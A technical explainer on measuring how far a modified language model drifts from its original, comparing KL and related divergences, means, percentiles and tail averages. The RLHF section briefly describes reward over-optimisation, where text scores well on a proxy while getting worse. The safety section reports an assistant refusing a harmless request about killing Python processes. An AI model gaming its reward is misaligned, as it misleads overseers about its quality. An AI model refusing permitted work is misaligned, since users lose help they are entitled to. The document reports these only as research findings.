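# Average and tail divergence as limits on how far a modified language model drifts

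## What it means to measure a model's drift

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, choosing one, and repeating the process with that token added to the text. Developers modify most models after the first round of training. They may train a model further to be more helpful, push its internal states toward some topic or tone, overwrite outdated facts, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each change can also alter the model's behaviour on text unrelated to its purpose.

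A common safeguard is a divergence budget, a stated limit on how far the modified model's output probabilities may move from those of the original, or reference, model. Developers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and limit its average over many positions in many texts. This average can stay low even when the probabilities change drastically for a few tokens or prompts. How much of this change the average misses depends on what is included in it.

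### One prompt, two distributions

Take the prompt "For a headache, try some" and suppose that only three tokens can follow it.

| Next token | Reference | Modified | Term in KL(modified‖reference) | Term in KL(reference‖modified) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tea | 0.39 | 0.30 | −0.08 | +0.10 | 0.09 |
| whisky | 0.01 | 0.10 | +0.23 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
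| Result | | | 0.15 nats | 0.08 nats | 0.09 (half the sum) |

The last column gives the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and equals the probability mass moved. Here, nine percentage points moved from tea to whisky.

KL works with ratios instead. For each token, take the logarithm of the first-named model's probability divided by the second's, weight it by the first-named model's probability, and add up:

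KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change the value, because the average is weighted by the probabilities of whichever model is named first.

KL(modified‖reference) grows large when the modified model gives substantial probability to a token that the reference model gave almost none. Whisky is such a token. If the reference model had given it 0.001 instead of 0.01, its term would have been 0.46 nats instead of 0.23, and each further tenfold reduction would add another 0.23. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes putting the modified model first as the usual order for penalties in training.

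Unlike KL(modified‖reference), which is sensitive to new behaviour, KL(reference‖modified) is sensitive to lost behaviour. If we swap the two columns, so that the modification cuts whisky from 0.10 to 0.01, this order gives the 0.15. If the modification cuts whisky to zero and its share goes to tea, KL(reference‖modified) becomes infinite, while KL(modified‖reference) is only 0.12.

The order of the two models in the KL divergence affects what training produces. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) proved that a student model trained to convergence on KL(teacher‖student) ends up with more spread-out probabilities than its teacher, because it has to cover everything the teacher might produce. Training on KL(student‖teacher) usually narrowed the student's probabilities. The order barely matters when the two models are close. If the modification in the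 table had moved only half a percentage point from tea to whisky, the two orders would have given 0.0011 and 0.0010 nats.

KL also limits total variation, which cannot exceed the square root of half the KL in nats. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states this standard inequality in its background section. If the KL at a token is 0.01 nats, at most about 7 percentage points of probability move. Total variation places no such limit on KL, as the infinite value above shows.

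### From one token to a whole response

The same formula applies to entire responses, with the sum running over every response the models could write. Nobody can carry out that sum for a real language model, since the set of possible strings is infinite, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The chain rule breaks it into manageable pieces. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Average over responses written by the first-named model, and each position contributes its token KL, given the text before it. Zucchet and Linderman write out the proof. In words:

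sequence KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over positions, of the expected token KL(P‖Q), on text written by P

Even a small KL divergence per token adds up over a long response. A mean of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which means that the first-named model's responses are, in the geometric mean, about 150 times as probable under that model as under the other. Any reported KL should therefore come with a response length or a statement that it is per token.

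The measured divergence also depends on which model wrote the text. Suppose the headache example continues for one more token. After "water" or "tea", the two models predict the same continuations with the same probabilities, but after "whisky" their token KL(modified‖reference) is 2 nats. The modified model writes "whisky" one time in ten, so on its own text the second token adds 0.20 nats, and the sequence KL(modified‖reference) is 0.35. The reference model writes "whisky" one time in a hundred, so on its text the second token adds only 0.02, for a total of 0.17. The token divergences are the same in both cases, but the one after "whisky" barely counts in the second total because the reference model rarely writes that word. That total is a valid average of token KL, but it is not the sequence KL in either order. Zucchet and Linderman point out that defining a divergence over sequences determines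 whose text to use, while defining it token by token leaves the choice open. Many developers use that freedom to measure on text written by people, which neither model may ever produce.

In practice, developers sample some responses and average the log ratios, but this estimate of the KL can be negative even though the KL itself cannot. In the one-token example, the log ratio is 0 for water, −0.26 for tea and +2.30 for whisky. Ten draws from the modified model contain no whisky about a third of the time, and the estimate is then almost always negative. Amini and colleagues propose sampling only the preceding text and computing the next-token KL exactly, over the full vocabulary, at each position. This estimate is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. They tested it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning toward positive film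 reviews, and their estimates varied less than those from any other method they compared.

### Three ways to modify a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's weights through further training, which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, and optimising it too hard produces poor text that still scores well. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in an extremely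 wrong answer.

Activation steering modifies a model's hidden states without changing its weights. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, and steering adds a vector to it. A common method is to average the hidden states over texts that have some property, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and add the difference at a chosen strength. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built vectors this way from positive and negative Yelp reviews, among other texts. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, optimise a separate vector for each position as the model runs, and add it just before the hidden state is converted into token probabilities. With either method, adding too large a vector takes the hidden state outside the range the model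 normally produces, and the text can become incoherent.

Weight editing permanently overwrites a few of a model's weights to replace a particular fact, such as where somebody works. The main methods first find the layer and the token in the question that most strongly determine the answer, then calculate a small change to the weights there, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*. ROME, an early method, changes one weight matrix for one fact. Its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass, according to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026). Edits have side effects because the same matrices also hold other facts.

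### Penalties, constraints and stopping rules

A penalty discourages drift without forbidding it. The standard RLHF form that Lambert gives maximises the reward minus a weight λ times KL(modified‖reference). If λ is 0.1, each extra nat of KL lowers this total unless it raises the reward by at least 0.1. The model can keep drifting as long as the gain in reward outweighs the penalty, so a penalty sets no ceiling by itself, and developers who want one have to adjust λ and check the resulting KL. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tunes λ in this way to control the KL at the end of training.

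A hard constraint rules out any modification whose divergence exceeds a set limit. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) applies one to steering by choosing, from a fixed list of strengths, the largest that keeps KL(reference‖modified) for the next token under a threshold. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, for a suitable λ, the penalised problem is the Lagrangian form of maximising reward subject to a KL limit. Finding a suitable λ is difficult.

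Under a stopping rule, developers monitor the KL during training and stop when it reaches the ceiling. This crude method may work nearly as well as a KL penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton varied the penalty and tracked a gold reward, a better score that the proxy reward stood in for. The penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL. It only made progress level off sooner, much as early stopping would, though the researchers warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings.

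Some developers now set no KL limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* cites large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without the KL penalty, at least one of which used rewards computed by fixed rules. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues, however, that training without any constraint often ends in incoherent output. Lambert finds that most implementations of RLHF, where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, still use the penalty as of 2026.

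### The four choices in a divergence budget

Anyone setting a drift budget has to choose a distance, a statistic to summarise it, the prompts on which to measure it, and a way to enforce the limit. The distance can be KL divergence in either direction, total variation, or a stricter measure such as a Rényi or chi-squared divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. The statistic can be a mean, a high percentile or a maximum.

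Published budgets differ on all four. Sadeghi and Becker wanted to compare steering directions fairly, so they adjusted the strength of each until all had the same mean KL on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), which audits whether steering effects are specific to the intended concept, did much the same over a horizon of 16 tokens.

| Budget | Distance | Summary | Text | Enforcement |
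|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF penalty (Lambert) | KL(modified‖reference) | Mean over sampled responses | Training prompts, answered by the modified model | Penalty |
| Sadeghi and Becker | KL(reference‖modified) | Mean, next token only | Neutral Wikipedia sentences | Strength set to reach a fixed value |
| Luo and colleagues | KL(reference‖modified) | Mean, 16-token horizon | Neutral prompts | Strength set to land between 0.09 and 0.11 |
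| *Neural Procedural Memory* | KL(reference‖modified) | None: one token at a time | The text in progress | Hard constraint |

A "KL of 0.1" could describe any of these rows, with a different meaning in each. A next-token KL of 0.1 is a visible shift, but a sequence KL of 0.1 over 500 tokens averages 0.0002 nats per token, which is almost nothing. Luo and colleagues say their budget holds only for their prompts, horizon and model settings. Sadeghi and Becker warn that the text matters too, because two interventions with equal KL on neutral sentences may disrupt a particular task to different degrees.

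### The harms a budget is meant to limit

A divergence does not depend on what the tokens mean. If "honey" replaced "whisky" in the first table, every figure would stay the same. Divergence also does not measure whether the drift does any damage, which evaluators score separately, under roughly three headings.

**Incoherence** means that a model's text loses fluency, strays from its subject or becomes repetitive. The traditional measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token that a model assigns to the text. A perplexity of 14 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. *VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models toward chosen human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, and treats the increase as minimal degradation.

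Perplexity is a poor guide to fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used an outside model to measure the perplexity of text from 48 combinations of model and conditioning method, and had a second language model rate the same text for fluency. The rank correlation between perplexity and the fluency ratings was zero. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a steered model that kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" scored well on perplexity. The share of distinct words in a text tracked the ratings far better, with a correlation of 0.81.

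Ratings by a language model have become the main alternative, and they seem sound enough for comparing averages. For single responses the evidence is mixed. Macocco and colleagues found substantial agreement with human raters (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found an item-by-item correlation of only 0.19 on fluency. In that study 77% of the fluency ratings were at the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, the low correlation is a concern for anyone trying to find the few broken responses that an average conceals.

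**Capability loss** means that the modified model gets things wrong that the reference model got right. Evaluators usually run a benchmark before and after the modification, often MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Macocco and colleagues object that recognising the right option says little about how a model now writes. In editing research the usual check is accuracy on facts that nobody meant to change, but Liu and colleagues found that this accuracy can stay nearly flat while the model drifts. They made 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters while weakening, by a factor of ten thousand, the term that protects other knowledge. Mean KL(reference‖modified) on unrelated questions rose from 0.015 to 0.55, and the share of those questions on which the most probable next token changed rose from about 5% to 26%. Exact-match accuracy stayed between 22%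 and 24% throughout. They conclude that the accuracy score is too blunt, and they are probably right, since it requires one exact wording and even the unedited model scored only 21%. But the figures are also consistent with much of the drift being harmless, and KL does not distinguish harmless drift from harmful drift.

**Unsafe behaviour** covers responses that help with dangerous requests or are toxic or abusive. Evaluators give the model harmful prompts and count how often it complies and how often it refuses, or run a classifier over its output. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), studies of steering for safety have mostly measured only those rates and neglected coherence. A model that answered every dangerous request with gibberish would look very safe by such a count. Evaluators also need to measure how often a model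 refuses harmless requests. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" the Python processes on a server, and researchers have since built benchmarks that count such refusals.

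## Mean, percentile and maximum: what each summary shows and hides

Measuring drift on real text gives one token divergence per position, often tens of thousands in total, which a budget has to reduce to a single number. Most of the budgets compared above use the mean. Unlike any percentile or the maximum, the mean has the advantage of adding up to the sequence KL on the first-named model's text. But very different patterns of drift can have the same mean.

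### Two models with the same mean

Suppose a developer measures two modified models on 10,000 positions. Model A differs from the reference model by 0.01 nats at every position. Model B matches the reference model exactly at 9,980 positions and differs from it by 5 nats at the other 20.

| Summary | Model A (nats) | Model B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0 |
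| 99.9th percentile | 0.01 | 5 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 5 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.01 | 1 |

Few readers would notice a drift of 0.01 nats, but a drift of 5 nats is much easier to notice. KL(modified‖reference) reaches 5 when, for instance, the modified model is certain to write a token that the reference model gave a probability of 0.7%. At those 20 positions, model B is in effect a different model from the reference.

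How much the 20 positions matter depends on where they fall. If they are spread independently, each token has a 0.2% chance of being one of them. A 500-token response then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.998^500) of containing at least one, so most users would encounter one in their first response. If all 20 fall on one kind of prompt, such as questions about drug doses, most users never encounter them, but the few who ask such questions encounter several at once. The table can't be used to distinguish these cases because its figures are calculated without regard to which response each position came from.

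A percentile doesn't show how large the values above it are. Model B's 99th percentile is zero, and it would still be zero if the 20 divergences were 50 nats instead of 5. The 99.9th percentile is 5 nats, but it would also be zero if there were ten or fewer of these divergences.

Percentiles also do not add up over a sequence. If model B's 20 spikes are spread independently, about 1.2% of six-token runs contain a spike. The 99th percentile of the total divergence over a run is therefore 5 nats, even though the 99th percentile at each position is zero. A developer can't infer the 99th percentile for even a short phrase from the 99th percentile at each token.

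The maximum shows the largest divergence in a sample, however rare, but it depends on sample size. The largest divergence is zero in 82% of 100-position samples from model B, but in only 14% of 1,000-position samples. In real models, where divergences vary continuously, the maximum tends to rise as developers measure more text, so two maxima are comparable only when their samples are similar in size. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the maximum token divergence over every possible context. No sample covers every context, so a sampled maximum is only a lower bound on that quantity. A small mean doesn't limit it either, because the worst context can be arbitrarily rare.

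### The mean of the worst 1%

Banks ran into the same problem with value at risk, a percentile of a portfolio's possible losses. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, objected that it gives the smallest loss among the worst cases and ignores how bad the rest are, so two portfolios with the same value at risk can carry very different risks. Their alternative, expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst cases.

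The expected shortfall of drift is the average divergence over the 1% of positions where divergence is highest. For model B, those are 100 positions, of which 20 have a divergence of 5 nats and 80 have none, so the expected shortfall is 1 nat. For model A, it is 0.01 nats.

When positions tie at the 99th percentile, a tail average over every position at or above it can include more than 1% of positions. Model B's 99th percentile is zero and no position is below zero, so this average would cover every position and equal the ordinary mean, 0.01. Acerbi and Tasche correct for this by subtracting the surplus cases, so that exactly the stated share remains. Such ties occur in practice, for instance when developers compare only the most probable tokens and many positions come out at exactly zero.

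The expected shortfall of a sum of divergences is also never more than the sum of their separate expected shortfalls. The worst 1% of six-token runs is one selection of runs, so at each position the average divergence over that selection cannot exceed the average over the worst 1% of runs at that position. Adding up these averages for the six positions gives the limit. For model B the limit is 6 nats, and the actual expected shortfall of the runs is about 5.

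Reporting the mean of the worst 1% of positions alongside the overall mean shows how concentrated the drift is, which neither mean shows alone. Because divergences cannot be negative, the mean of the worst 1% can be at most 100 times the overall mean. It reaches 100 times only when those positions account for all the drift, as in Model B. In Model A the ratio is 1, the lowest possible value.

Expected shortfall is still an average, so twenty positions at 5 nats and a hundred positions at 1 nat give the same value at this level. A developer who cares about the difference also needs a higher level or the maximum.

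### How much data a tail needs

Only ten of 10,000 positions lie above the 99.9th percentile, so the estimate depends on about ten observations, or on just one if the sample has 1,000 positions. A developer who tested model B on 1,000 positions would take the second-largest value as the 99.9th percentile. That value would be zero 41% of the time, which is how often the sample would contain at most one spike.

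*Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling* (2009) reports a simulation in which high percentiles of a heavy-tailed distribution were estimated by plain sampling, using 10,000 values each time and 100 repetitions. Estimates of the 99th percentile, whose true value was 14.2, had a standard deviation of 0.3 across repetitions. For the 99.9th percentile, whose true value was 25.7, the standard deviation was 2.2. The method failed at the 99.999th percentile, above which a sample of 10,000 contains 0.1 values on average. Its estimates there averaged 5.3, against a true value of 103.

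Expected shortfall is usually harder to estimate than the percentile where it starts. In simulations with 1,000 observations, *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (2016) found that estimates of the 99th percentile had a standard deviation of 0.14, while estimates of the expected shortfall beyond it had a standard deviation of 0.33 and were too low on average. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) describes the same pattern as typical of heavy-tailed losses and adds that expected shortfall does not exist when the mean is infinite. The mean of KL(reference‖modified) can be infinite, because the divergence is infinite whenever the modified model gives zero probability to a token that the reference model could produce.

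These simulations use financial losses, so the exact ratios would differ for token divergences. But the same reason applies to both: expected shortfall is noisier than a percentile because it depends on the size of the values beyond that percentile. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) found that dependence between observations makes the problem worse in overlapping financial data, and the tokens of one response also depend on each other.

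The mean can also vary between samples. If model B's spikes occur independently at a rate of 0.2%, a fresh sample of 10,000 positions will typically contain four or five more or fewer than the expected 20. That changes model B's mean by more than 20%, while model A's mean stays the same.

If a developer measures 10,000 independent positions and finds no spike, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, about 14% of 500-token responses would contain at least one spike.

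### Pooling by token or by prompt

Suppose a model gives two responses, a 10-token refusal and a 990-token essay, and the only drift is 5 nats on the first token of the refusal. The mean over all 1,000 tokens is 0.005 nats. Averaging within each response first, then across the two, gives 0.25 nats, which is fifty times as much. Both figures are correct, but the first weights every token equally and the second weights every response equally.

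The gap is usually smaller than that. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and counted the positions where the two versions preferred different next tokens. These made up 4.0% of all tokens pooled together, while averaging the rates of individual responses gave 4.5%. The pooled figure was lower because long responses had proportionally fewer disagreements and weighed more in the pool.

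Pooling by prompt can also distinguish the two cases that the first table could not. Suppose model B's 10,000 positions come from 20 responses of 500 tokens each, all to different prompts. If each response contains one spike, every response has a mean of 0.01 nats per token. If one response contains all 20 spikes, its mean is 0.2 nats per token and the other 19 responses have means of zero.

The drawback is that the sample shrinks from ten thousand positions to 20 prompts. If a modification goes wrong on one prompt in a hundred, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of those prompts. Lowering that chance requires more prompts rather than longer responses.

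Length also distorts the token average because drift is uneven within a response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measured the KL between models trained with reinforcement learning and their originals at each token position. It was largest in the opening tokens, whichever model had written the text, and fell sharply afterwards. A developer could therefore lower such a model's mean KL considerably by letting it write twice as much, without changing the model.

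### How concentrated the changes from reinforcement learning are

Models A and B are extremes. The best evidence on which of them real models resemble comes from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program marks the model's final answer, usually to a mathematics problem, as right or wrong. Models trained this way look much more like B.

In *Sparse but Critical* (March 2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with two versions of it trained this way. One was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative recipe, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets each update raise a token's probability further. The trained models answered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the researchers compared the trained and original models' probabilities at every position in those answers.

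These results use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences from each model's distribution to the average of the two distributions. Unlike KL, it is symmetric and can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This cap stops a few extreme values from dominating an average, but it also makes large changes hard to tell apart. When a modified model becomes certain of a token, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.67 nats if KL(modified‖reference) is 5 nats and 0.69 if it is 10. The results therefore measure how many positions changed well, but measure how extreme the worst changes were poorly.

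Divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO. The researchers computed these figures only on the most probable tokens, the ones the model could sample under their settings, but found the same sparsity when they estimated divergence over the full distributions. During one DAPO run on a smaller model, the 95th and 99th percentiles rose faster than the lower ones, so the drift became more concentrated.

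One of their comparisons reproduces the A-and-B problem with real models. They trained a smaller model twice with DAPO, once with a looser limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability and once with a tighter one. The tighter limit left more positions almost unchanged but produced larger divergences at the highest percentiles. Which model drifted more, and which limit a developer would prefer, therefore depends on the summary used.

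Such sparsity depends on the training method. When Meng and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions instead, many more positions changed, throughout the response. Sparsity also varies among reinforcement learning methods. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that a model trained with GRPO, which SimpleRL and DAPO build on, stayed close to the original at most positions, while the paper's own method produced far more positions with large shifts.

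Meng and colleagues then tested whether the few positions that changed mattered, using a procedure they call cross-sampling. The original model writes an answer token by token, but the trained model supplies the next token whenever the divergence between the two models exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03 nats. After a set number of these interventions, the original model finishes alone. In the reverse version, the trained model writes and the original model supplies tokens at the high-divergence positions. The counts below are for AIME 2024 and leave out cases where both models would have written the same token.

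| Main writer | Training recipe | Tokens swapped per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8% | Over 25% |
| Trained | SimpleRL | 29 | 5% | 26% | Under 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8% | Over 44% |
| Trained | DAPO | 173 | 10.1% | 45% | Under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token accounted for the gain. Even the first few swaps measurably changed accuracy, because every later token depends on them.

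Part of this result is built into the design. If the trained model supplies the token wherever the two models differ noticeably, the mixture's output is bound to resemble the trained model's. Meng and colleagues prove a version of this. When the threshold is on KL, the sequence KL from the mixture to the trained model is at most the threshold times the expected number of positions without an intervention. The problem is more severe in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), which takes each model's most probable token at every position and uses the trained model's where the two disagree. The paper reports that this reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, but that was almost guaranteed because the resulting text is very nearly the trained model's own answer.

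The experiments show that changing tokens at a few positions can recover most of the trained model's accuracy, and two controls show that the choice of token matters as well as the position. When Akgül and colleagues inserted random plausible tokens instead of the trained model's, accuracy was no better than the original model's. Zhang and colleagues used the trained model's tokens where the two models' top choices differed and let the original model sample at random elsewhere, so full recovery was not guaranteed. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the original model's own top choice at the later disagreements raised it to only 14.7%.

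### Large divergences that improve the model

In the reverse experiment with SimpleRL, putting 29 of the original model's tokens back into each answer removes some of the sharpest differences between the two models. This would look like less drift under a drift budget based on any of the summaries above, but it also cuts the model's accuracy by about two thirds.

The reason is that training acts mostly where the original model gave several continuations substantial probability. Suppose that after a line of working, the original model gives "So" a probability of 60% and "Wait" 30%, and that continuing with "Wait" leads it to check its work and reach more correct answers. Training might raise "Wait" to 95% and reduce "So" to 5%. KL(modified‖reference) at that position is then just under 1 nat, a hundred times the mean in the first example, and this is the change the developer wanted. Most other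 positions, such as the next digit of a sum, had only one sensible continuation, and training leaves them unchanged.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, scored a model's mathematical text before and after training and found that the more uncertain the model had been about a token, the more training changed that token's log probability (rank correlation 0.95). Five per cent of the tokens accounted for half of the total change. Akgül and colleagues found that when training changed the model's top choice, the new choice had been, on average, roughly the original model's second choice.

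As a rough guide, promoting a plausible second choice produces a divergence of about 1 nat, while forcing a token to which the reference model gave almost no probability produces 5 or more. Meng and colleagues found few cases of the second kind. Even under DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices at high-divergence positions had an original probability below 1%. A spike of 5 nats therefore deserves more suspicion than one of 1 nat, but I would not claim more than that, because the method in *Rebellious Student* deliberately promotes very unlikely tokens to get reasoning that the original model would not produce. It promotes tokens with an original probability below 0.1% more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with.

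The size of a divergence cannot show whether a change is harmful, because it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. At the start of an answer to a dangerous request, replacing "Sure" with "Sorry" can produce as large a divergence as replacing "Sorry" with "Sure", so someone has to read the text at the positions where the divergence is largest.

A growing tail sometimes has little effect on task performance. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) studied cross-entropy, the negative log probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Like the mean of a divergence between two models, mean cross-entropy can be raised by a few large values. The researchers taught a small model 120 invented facts in twelve passes through the data. After the fifth pass, mean cross-entropy rose by 60% because a small share of tokens got much worse, but the failure rate on test questions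 rose only from 12% to 15%. Over the whole run, the failure rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the median cross-entropy, 0.27 with the mean and −0.09 with the 99th percentile.

That evidence comes from one small model on one narrow task, and a test of recall would not detect a rare, severe failure elsewhere. Still, it is a reason not to simply replace the mean with a high percentile. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting a few percentiles next to the mean and looking more closely when these measures rank the models differently. The tool documented in llama.cpp's *Perplexity* already reports both for compressed models.

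## What a small average still permits

A small mean KL does not rule out that some behaviour has become thousands of times more common, even if a developer could measure the mean perfectly over every prompt and every possible response.

### The least divergence a rare behaviour needs

Suppose a reader can recognise a certain behaviour in a finished response, such as telling a patient to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Suppose also that the reference model does this in one response in a million and the modified model does it in one in a hundred. How small can the sequence KL between the two models be?

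To find out, sort all possible responses into two groups, those that show the behaviour and those that don't, and compare only the probability each model gives to each group. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes like this can never raise a divergence, a consequence that *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states for any finite grouping. The two-group divergence is therefore a lower limit on the full one. If the behaviour has probability q under the reference model and p under the modified model:

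KL(modified‖reference) ≥ p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With q = 0.000001 and p = 0.01, the first term is 0.01 × ln(10,000) = 0.092 and the second is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) = −0.010. The total is 0.082 nats. A modification can reach this minimum exactly by making every response in the first group 10,000 times as probable and scaling all the others down by 1%. Spread over 500 tokens, 0.082 nats is 0.00016 nats per token, about a sixtieth of the 0.01 nats that Model A drifted at every position.

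The minimum KL is small because KL takes the logarithm of the ratio, which turns 10,000 into 9.2, and multiplies the result by the behaviour's new probability, only 0.01. If the behaviour's original probability were one in a trillion, the minimum would rise only to 0.22 nats. KL(reference‖modified), which is less sensitive to new behaviour, can be as low as 0.010 nats.

### Divergences that weight large ratios more

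Two alternatives to KL charge more for large ratios. van Erven and Harremoës (2012) define both in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a reference paper on their properties:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P − Q)² / Q

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ P^α × Q^(1 − α)

The first is the chi-squared divergence and the second is the Rényi divergence of order α. The Rényi divergence is easiest to interpret at order 2, where it is the logarithm of the average ratio P/Q over outcomes drawn from P. KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. A single very large ratio can dominate the average ratio but barely change the average logarithm. The Rényi divergence never decreases as α increases. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, and it approaches the maximum log ratio as α grows without limit. The order-2 value, D₂, equals ln(1 + χ²), so KL ≤ D₂ ≤ χ².

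The data-processing inequality holds at every order, so the same two groups give a minimum for each measure.

| Measure | Calculation | Least value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 − 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| KL(modified‖reference) | 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) | 0.08 nats |
| Rényi, order 2 | ln(0.01²/0.000001 + 0.99²/0.999999) = ln(100.98) | 4.6 nats |
| Maximum log ratio | ln(0.01/0.000001) = ln(10,000) | 9.2 nats |

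The chi-squared divergence, which is not in nats, is at least 99.98.

Developers usually work in reverse, starting with a budget and asking what it allows. The next table gives the highest probability that a one-in-a-million behaviour can reach under each budget, when the budget covers the whole response.

| Budget | KL(modified‖reference) | Rényi, order 2 | Maximum log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.033% | 0.00011% |
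| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.00027% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A mean divergence of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens permits a one-in-a-million behaviour to appear in two responses out of five. The last row is the same for every measure because of an identity in van Erven and Harremoës. If the modified model always shows the behaviour and otherwise keeps the reference model's relative probabilities, the divergence is −ln q at every order.

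That identity also shows how averaging over prompts can undo the benefit of a stronger measure. Suppose a modification makes the behaviour certain on 1% of prompts and changes nothing on the rest. Each affected prompt has a divergence of 13.8 nats at every order, but even the maximum log ratio averages only 0.14 nats over all prompts. The limit therefore has to apply to each prompt separately or to a single divergence computed over prompts and responses together. In this example, that joint divergence is 9.2 nats at order 2.

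Stronger measures don't solve the sampling problem either. If 100 responses from the modified model in the first example happen to contain no case of the rare behaviour, the order-2 estimate could be −0.01 nats, although the true value is 4.6. Over an unlimited set of outcomes, the true value may be infinite. *Regularized Estimation of Information via High Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) notes that Rényi and chi-squared divergences can both be infinite when KL is finite.

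### Why the choice hardly matters for small changes

These measures can differ by a factor of a hundred here, but for small enough changes most of them give the same information. KL, chi-squared and total variation are all f-divergences, which have the form Σ Q × f(P/Q) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. KL uses f(t) = t ln t, chi-squared uses (t − 1)², and total variation uses |t − 1|/2.

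When every ratio P/Q is close to 1, the first few terms of the Taylor series around 1 approximate a smooth f well. The constant term is zero, and the linear terms sum to zero because P and Q both sum to 1. The quadratic terms sum to ½ f″(1) × χ². Every smooth f-divergence is therefore approximately a fixed multiple of chi-squared, and so of every other smooth f-divergence. KL is about half of chi-squared in either order, and the Rényi divergence of order α is about α/2 times chi-squared. Total variation is an exception because |t − 1| has a kink at t = 1, so it has no second derivative there.

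In the headache example, half the chi-squared divergence approximates KL(modified‖reference) more closely as the shift from tea to whisky gets smaller. The KL is only 36% of that value when nine percentage points move, 87% when half a point moves, and 98% when a twentieth of a point moves.

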